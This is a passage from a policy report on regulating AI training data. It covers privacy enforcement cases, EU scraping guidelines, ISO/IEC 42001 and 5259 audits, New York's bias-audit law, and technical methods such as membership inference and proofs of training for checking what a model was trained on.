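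The fine took until December 2024, when the Garante announced a €15 million penalty. It found that OpenAI had trained ChatGPT on personal data without first identifying an adequate legal basis and had not been transparent about it. It also ordered a six-month public information campaign. OpenAI appealed, and a Rome court annulled the decision in March 2026. The block therefore achieved more than the fine, even though the Garante never ruled on how much personal data a training set may contain. Neither measure changed the models that OpenAI had already trained.

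### The European guidelines on scraping

The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national regulators, has tried to turn these cases into common rules. In a December 2024 opinion requested by Ireland, it advised that an AI model trained on personal data counts as anonymous only if the chance of extracting that data is insignificant. It also advised that regulators may order a company to erase an unlawfully trained model if lesser measures would not be enough. That remedy would be much the same as the FTC's, but none of the actions in Ireland, Italy or Britain went that far.

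The Board's draft guidelines 03/2026 deal with web scraping for generative AI. Their most difficult subject is specially protected data, such as information about health, religion or sexuality, which Article 9 of the GDPR generally forbids companies to process. A crawler that collects billions of pages will inevitably pick some up. Jameson, in *Mind the gap*, an article by a data protection lawyer at Bird & Bird, explains that the Board would let such incidental collection fall outside the ban, case by case, on four conditions:

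- the processing resembles the activity of a search engine
- the developer did not intend to collect the data
- it was genuinely difficult to tell beforehand whether the scraping would capture it
- the developer has measures to prevent its spread

An investigator could test some of this. A developer that crawled a patients' forum could hardly argue that it did not expect to collect health data. To check the measures against spreading such data, the investigator could ask the chatbot about the health of a few hundred people whose details are online. The comparison with search engines is more doubtful, because a search engine links to a page that its owner can later correct or delete, while a model may repeat the details long after that.

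The exemption covers only "incidental and residual" collection. If one page in a thousand still contains health data after filtering, a corpus of ten billion pages has ten million such pages. A developer and a regulator could disagree about whether that is residual, because the share is small but the number is large. China's GB/T 45654 avoids this dispute by allowing no sensitive item in its sample without a legal ground, so a developer knows in advance what an assessor will count.

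### Did the regulators need a standard?

| Action | Yardstick | Main evidence | Time taken | Effect on models already trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canada and OpenAI | Consent, appropriate purpose and five other duties | OpenAI's submissions, staff interviews, tests of ChatGPT | Three years | None, as OpenAI had retired them |
| Britain and ten developers | Four expectations based on data protection law | Mainly the companies' own accounts | About two years | None known |
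| Ireland and Meta | GDPR principles | Meta's plans and risk assessments | 11 months | Not relevant, as the changes came before training |
| Ireland and X | Urgent risk to users' rights | A default setting that users could see | Days for the suspension | None, as Grok stayed available |
| Italy and OpenAI | Legal basis and transparency | OpenAI's notices and its answers to questions | Four weeks for the block, 21 months for the fine | None |

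These actions are reasonable evidence that privacy law can be enforced without a standard. OpenAI masked personal data that it had previously left in, Meta delayed its training by almost a year, and X gave up using a set of posts. China's campaigns are backed by detailed tests, but they have produced no comparable public record of a named developer changing its training data on a regulator's orders.

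Privacy regulators succeeded mostly where they could see that something was missing, such as a privacy notice, a retention schedule or a way to object. When they had to decide how much personal data is too much, they negotiated with each company. The outcomes depended on what the company offered, and no figure was published that another company could copy. Large developers could ask officials what would satisfy them, but a start-up that scrapes the web has no such contact and must guess from press releases.

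The lack of a standard does not explain all the delay. The Canadian investigation involved four offices and a new technology, and OpenAI disputed most of the findings. In Italy, the fine took 21 months and then failed in court. Later cases may go faster, because a regulator can now ask any developer whether it masks personal data before pre-training and expect an answer.

A standard would probably help most with that question. It could define the kinds of personal detail a filter must look for, which was disputed in Canada. OpenAI had trained its models to withhold "sensitive or private information", but its categories were narrower than the legal definition of personal information, which includes opinions and rumours about people. A standard could also set a sampling method and an error rate to report. It could not settle whether scraping needs consent, and it would do little for people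 whose details are already in a model.

Britain may get something similar without a standards body. The ICO is preparing a statutory code of practice on AI and automated decisions, which ICO (2026) listed in May among its areas of focus for the following year. British courts must take such codes into account where relevant, although breaching one is not itself an offence. If the code defined how to measure a privacy filter, the ICO could hold all ten companies to the same test, but if it only repeated that safeguards must "materially reduce risk", officials would still have to decide how much reduction is enough for each company.

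## What certificates and outside tests can show

Even a precise test for privacy filters would need an independent tester. Most providers of high-risk systems will assess themselves under the AI Act, and assessors applying China's standards work largely from the provider's own records. An outside auditor can examine those records more sceptically. Outsiders can also test a finished model, although the results are harder to interpret than they seem.

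### Following an ISO/IEC 42001 audit

ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, is the first international standard for an AI management system, meaning the policies, roles and procedures a company uses to run its AI work. Accredited certification bodies audit companies against it. According to *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* (2026), a certificate typically lasts three years, with a surveillance audit every year. Anthropic and Amazon Web Services both hold one.

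Annex A of the standard contains 38 controls, or specific safeguards, under nine objectives. Five of the controls concern data. They require a company to:

- set up and document processes for managing the data it uses to develop AI
- record how it acquired and selected the data
- define quality requirements and make sure the data meets them
- have a process for recording where data came from and what happened to it
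- document how it chooses methods for preparing data, such as cleaning and labelling

A company can leave out a control if it justifies the omission in a document called the statement of applicability. The company also decides which parts of its business the management system covers. A developer could therefore get a certificate covering the team that runs its chatbot but not the team that builds its pre-training corpus.

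Suppose the fictional hiring company applies for a certificate. The auditor first reads its policies, risk assessment and statement of applicability, then interviews staff and samples records. To check the quality control, the auditor would ask for the company's written requirements, pick some datasets, and look for test results and a signature. To check the provenance control, the auditor might trace one version of a dataset back to the client that supplied the applications, and read the contract. The auditor would also sample labelling instructions, internal audit reports and the log of past problems.

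The auditor would judge the data on women over 50 against the company's own minimum, however low. Sampling can also miss gaps. If four of the company's 40 datasets lack any record of origin, an auditor who picks six at random will miss all four about half the time.

An auditor who finds a serious failure withholds the certificate until the company fixes it, but usually accepts a plan for correcting a minor one. The company chooses and pays the certification body, though a national accreditation body supervises it. Losing a certificate is not illegal, and it matters mainly if customers require one.

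*CEDAR-42001* (2026), a method for extending these audits, says they mainly produce a finding on whether the management system conforms, backed by evidence and a list of failures. The finding does not cover the safety or security of a deployed system. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) adds that a certificate does not show that any system is lawful or fair, which the standard for certification bodies acknowledges. *Self-Certification of High-Risk AI Systems* (2026) points out that a certificate does not amount to compliance with the AI Act either. A developer could hold a valid certificate and still have pirated books in its training corpus.

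The audit's main benefit for regulators is probably the records it makes companies keep. *UGAF-ITS* (Butt, Iqbal and Iqbal, 2026) combines 154 obligations from ISO/IEC 42001, the AI Act and NIST's framework into 12 controls backed by 20 documents. In its transport examples, companies running systems across vehicles, roadsides and the cloud needed about 46 per cent fewer documents than if they handled each framework separately. This was a software exercise, and no auditor has tested whether the documents would be good enough.

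Companies may also treat the AI controls as an extension of their security paperwork. *TVS Sidekick* (2025) describes a supply chain company's AI assistant. The company began by mapping the requirements onto its existing management systems, including one for information security. That saves work, but security procedures cover who can access the data, not whether the data is representative. *LAAF* (2026), a framework for accountability in language model applications, dates the start of accredited certification to 2024 or 2025, so there is little evidence on how auditors handle the difference.

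### Measuring the data with ISO/IEC 5259

The ISO/IEC 5259 series concerns the data more directly. Its six parts cover terminology, quality measures, management requirements, processes, governance and visualisation, as listed in *AI Safety Assurance for Automated Vehicles* (2025). Part 2 contains the measures, most of which are simple ratios:

X = A / B

B is the number of items a requirement applies to, and A is the number that meet it. Suppose the hiring company has 200,000 applications with ten fields each, or two million values, and 40,000 values are missing. *Value completeness*, the share of values that are present, is A / B = 1,960,000 / 2,000,000, or 0.98.

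*Record completeness* is the share of applications with no gaps. If the missing values are spread across 40,000 of the 200,000 applications, it is 0.80. If they are all in 4,000 blank applications, it is 0.98. Two auditors with the same file would calculate the same scores, which ISO/IEC 42001 cannot ensure. But neither score would fall if the file contained no women over 50.

*From Big Data to Fast Data* (2026) explains that the series also defines data quality by whether the data meets the organisation's own requirements for a specific context. An auditor can therefore use the series to verify a company's numbers but has to accept the company's targets.

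Many of the measures are harder to calculate than completeness. In *Implementation Guidelines for Data Quality Metrics*, Jung, Restat and colleagues (2026) found that people hardly use the measures because the standards leave open how to apply them. The measure of syntactic accuracy, for example, counts syntactically accurate values, but doesn't include a way to recognise them. Jung and colleagues built software for 20 measures, and for many of these it uses a clean reference dataset to learn what is normal. They considered representativeness impossible to automate because it needs an expert's judgement.

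A test of the software added errors to a table of 1,000 hospital records. Replacing half the values in the affected columns with other values from the same column hardly changed the score for syntactic accuracy, because every wrong value was still a valid entry. A measure that used a language model to judge whether each value fitted the rest of its record fell by 0.57 on a scale from 0 to 1. An auditor who relied on the syntactic score could report almost perfect accuracy for columns that were half wrong. But auditors using different language models might get different scores on the second measure, which would weaken it as a standard.

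### New York's record with mandatory audits

No comparable study seems to have measured how well ISO/IEC 42001 audits work. The closest evidence comes from New York City's Local Law 144, which covers bias in hiring tools, not training data. Since July 2023, the law has required employers that use certain automated tools to hire or promote people to get an independent bias audit every year, publish a summary and notify applicants.

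The audit compares how often the tool selects people of different sexes, races and ethnicities. If it advances 30 per cent of women and 40 per cent of men, the women's impact ratio is 0.75. American employers often treat a ratio below 0.8 as a rough sign of possible discrimination, but Local Law 144 sets no minimum.

For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 student investigators looked for audit reports and notices from 391 employers and found 18 reports (5 per cent) and 13 notices (3 per cent). The other employers had not necessarily broken the law, because some may not have used a tool the law covers and others may have sent the notice by email. Employers also largely decide for themselves whether the law covers their tool, since coverage depends on how much weight they give its output. An outsider who finds no audit therefore cannot tell whether the employer should have published one.

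Gerchick et al. (2025) searched for published audits and had found 44 by November 2024, covering about 2 per cent of Fortune 500 companies. Nearly all the published audits reported ratios above 0.8. The tools may have been fair, but employers with bad results also had reasons not to publish them. The law's penalties for a continuing violation are at most $547,500 a year, and a discrimination case can cost much more.

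Auditors also had limited evidence, because most employers lease their tools and neither they nor their auditors usually have access to the vendor's training data. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) notes that the city's rules mostly leave auditors to decide how to access the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it.

The New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, reviewed New York City's enforcement of its AI hiring law from July 2023 to June 2025 and called it "ineffective". DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) summarises the findings. The city's consumer agency found one problem in the audits of 32 companies, while the comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits. The agency had not used its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology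 office. The city's hotline also misdirected 75 per cent of test calls about hiring tools, which made it harder for applicants to complain. The agency agreed to most of the comptroller's recommendations, including better training and demonstrations of the tools.

A law requiring outside audits of training data would probably face the same difficulties, especially if developers could decide whether it covered them. The comptroller could recheck the agency's work only because the employers had published their audits. Certification bodies generally keep their ISO/IEC 42001 audit reports confidential, so outsiders couldn't recheck those audits in the same way.

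### Checking a model without the developer's records

Several methods might show whether a developer trained on a particular text, or on the data it declared. The first three in the table work from the finished model. The last two need the developer's cooperation, but would make its records harder to fake.

| Method | How it works | What the checker needs |
|---|---|---|
| Membership inference | Tests whether the model finds a text suspiciously easy to predict | The probability the model gives each word, a similar model that never saw the text, and similar texts that the developer did not use |
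| Planted codes | A publisher hides a random code in its pages and later tests whether the model favours it | The same probabilities, and a code planted before the developer collected the pages |
| Extraction | Prompts the model until it reproduces long passages | Ordinary access to the model |
| Training log with replays | Records each training step and repeats a random few | The log, the model's starting state, and a developer who used the system throughout training |
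| Zero-knowledge proof | Proves mathematically that training followed declared steps, without revealing the data | The proof, and a published fingerprint of the data |

### Was this text in the training data?

Membership inference relies on the fact that training makes a model slightly better at predicting the texts it was trained on. A high probability alone is weak evidence that a text was in the training data, because some texts, such as standard legal notices, are easy to predict anyway. The stronger methods therefore subtract the probability given by a reference model that was not trained on the text.

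Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026), in *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, tested this under unusually good conditions. They matched 7,814 pairs of documents by source, length and difficulty, and chose one document from each pair at random. They then repeated a 50-billion-token stage in the training of OLMo 2 1B, a small open model, with the chosen documents added to the data. The original model, trained on almost exactly the same data in the same order, served as the reference.

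The main test identified only 3.8 per cent of the documents used once in training when its threshold was set to wrongly flag 1 per cent of unused documents. Without a reference model, the methods did little better than guessing.

Suppose a publisher tests a million documents, and the developer used 2,000 of them. The test would correctly flag 76 and wrongly flag 9,980, so more than 99 per cent of the flagged documents would be false positives. The test works better on repeated text. It caught 79 per cent of papers that the model had been trained on eight times, although this figure comes from only about 100 pairs. An article copied widely across the web is therefore easier to detect than a post on a small blog.

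The method works much better for collections of documents, because small effects add up. With 13 matched pairs, Banaei and colleagues had an 80 per cent chance of detecting that the model had trained on a collection. They used the usual 5 per cent significance level, at which one innocent developer in twenty would fail the test. When they used a published earlier version of the model as the reference, they needed 87 pairs for the same chance of detection.

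Results also depend heavily on the choice of comparison texts. Training on some scientific papers made held-out scientific papers easier for the model to predict, and this effect was larger than the effect of training on a paper itself. A publisher that compared its physics papers with cooking blogs could therefore appear to prove that a developer had trained on those papers when it had not.

A newspaper might instead compare how a model responds to its published articles and to drafts it never published. Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024) object in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data* that other sites quote and summarise published articles, so a model can become familiar with an article's contents without training on the article itself.

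They argue more broadly that nobody can establish how often such a test would flag an innocent developer. To find out, the checker would have to train the same model again without the disputed text. Banaei and colleagues came close to doing this because the institute behind OLMo had published its data, recipe and the random seed that fixed the order of training. For a model such as GPT-6 Astra, only OpenAI has that information, and retraining would be extremely expensive. Ertan, Böge and colleagues (2026) found in *On the Evidentiary Limits of Membership Inference for Copyright Auditing* that a developer can also weaken the test by rewording texts before training on them.

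A court therefore should not treat a membership test on one text as proof. Judges also have other evidence. Ertan and colleagues note that in *Bartz v. Anthropic*, a 2025 ruling on training with books, the court relied on documents and the company's admissions and considered no technical analysis of the model. A regulator could make better use of a test on a whole collection, by citing the result as a reason to demand the developer's records. The AI Office can already ask for access to a model, so it could obtain the model's probabilities, which developers often withhold from the public.

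### Planted codes and extraction

Zhang and colleagues recommend tests whose error rate a checker can calculate. Suppose a newspaper picks a code at random from a list of a million, adds it to its articles and keeps the list. Later it ranks all the codes by the probability the model assigns to them. If the model was not trained on the inserted code, that code is equally likely to have any rank, so the chance that it ranks in the top 100 is at most one in 10,000. The newspaper needs no reference model, and a judge can follow the arithmetic.

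The newspaper must plant the code before the developer collects the pages, so the method doesn't work for models that already exist. A positive result would be strong evidence that the developer used the pages. A negative result would be weak evidence that it didn't, because the developer's cleaning software may delete the code, and a code that appears only once in the training data may be too faint to detect.

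Extraction is easier to explain in court, because a chatbot cannot plausibly reproduce several paragraphs of a novel word for word by chance. The Munich court considered this kind of evidence when it ruled against OpenAI over memorised song lyrics. However, models memorise only a small part of their training data, so a developer could have trained on thousands of novels that no prompt will extract.

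Neither method shows how the developer got the text. The developer might have taken the novel from a pirate site, a licensed archive or a forum where a reader had pasted it. In a dispute over whether the source was lawful, the novelist would still need the developer's records or a witness.

### Tying a model to a declared dataset

A proof of training data gives the developer a way to show that it trained a model on the data it declared. Liu and Sharma (2026), in *Training Witnesses*, built a system that works roughly as follows:

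1. At each update, the software records fingerprints, or hashes, of the batch of data and of the model before and after the update.
2. It signs the entry and links it to the previous one, so that altering an old entry breaks the chain.
3. For a random 1 per cent of updates, it repeats the calculation with the declared data and checks that the result is the same.
4. A verifier later checks the chain, compares the final model with the log, and can look up whether a particular text is in it.

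The system made training take up to 19% longer, which a developer could probably accept. Liu and Sharma tested it only on models with up to 2 billion parameters, far smaller than leading commercial models.

The replays are good at catching undeclared data when it is spread over many updates. If a developer uses such data in 500 updates, the chance that at least one of them is replayed is 1 − 0.99^500, or 99.3 per cent. For ten updates the chance is under 10 per cent, and for one it is 1 per cent. A single update in the OLMo run covered about 2 million tokens, roughly the length of 15 novels. The system could therefore expose a developer that hid a pirate library, but it would probably miss a single hidden book.

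A regulator could not apply this system to models that are already trained, because the software has to run from the first update. Verifiers need the model's starting state, and they have to trust that the developer cannot tamper with the signing program, which runs on the developer's own machines. Developers could use secure chips instead, but then everyone would have to trust the chip maker.

Zero-knowledge proofs require less trust because they depend on mathematics, but they need much more computation. Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, report that one system takes two to four minutes to prove a single fine-tuning step for models of 3 to 13 billion parameters, about 1,000 times as long as the step itself. Proving 10,000 steps would take two to four weeks on one processor. Those steps adjust only a small add-on to the model, so proving all of pre-training would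 take far more computation. *OVIG* (2026), which proposes a less demanding check based on replays, also describes cryptographic proofs as too computationally intensive for routine training of large models.

Some systems that researchers call proofs of training do not prove how a model was trained. The proof in *zkLLMPoT* (2026) shows that a model gets a claimed score on some test texts. Its public statement includes the model's design, a fingerprint of its parameters, the texts and the score, but no fingerprint of the training data. This could still help with membership inference, since an auditor could choose a disputed novel as the test text and get a trustworthy score without seeing the model's parameters. Xia and colleagues report that the proof takes about two minutes for 512 tokens on a 13-billion-parameter model.

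Even a perfect proof of training would show only that the model came from a particular set of files. *Certification of Machine Learning Models via Directional Sharpness* (2026) states that its guarantee does not cover a provider that forges the dataset or chooses it freely, and that other work on proofs of training makes similar assumptions. A developer could label a pirated book as licensed, publish the fingerprint of the whole corpus and still produce a valid proof.

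Somebody would therefore still have to inspect the files, but a proof of training would make the inspection more reliable. Today, an inspector has to take a developer's word that the corpus it hands over is the one it trained on. If the developer had published a fingerprint of its corpus and a proof of training, the inspector could draw 4,000 items, as China's standards prescribe, and know that the developer had not swapped in a cleaner corpus.
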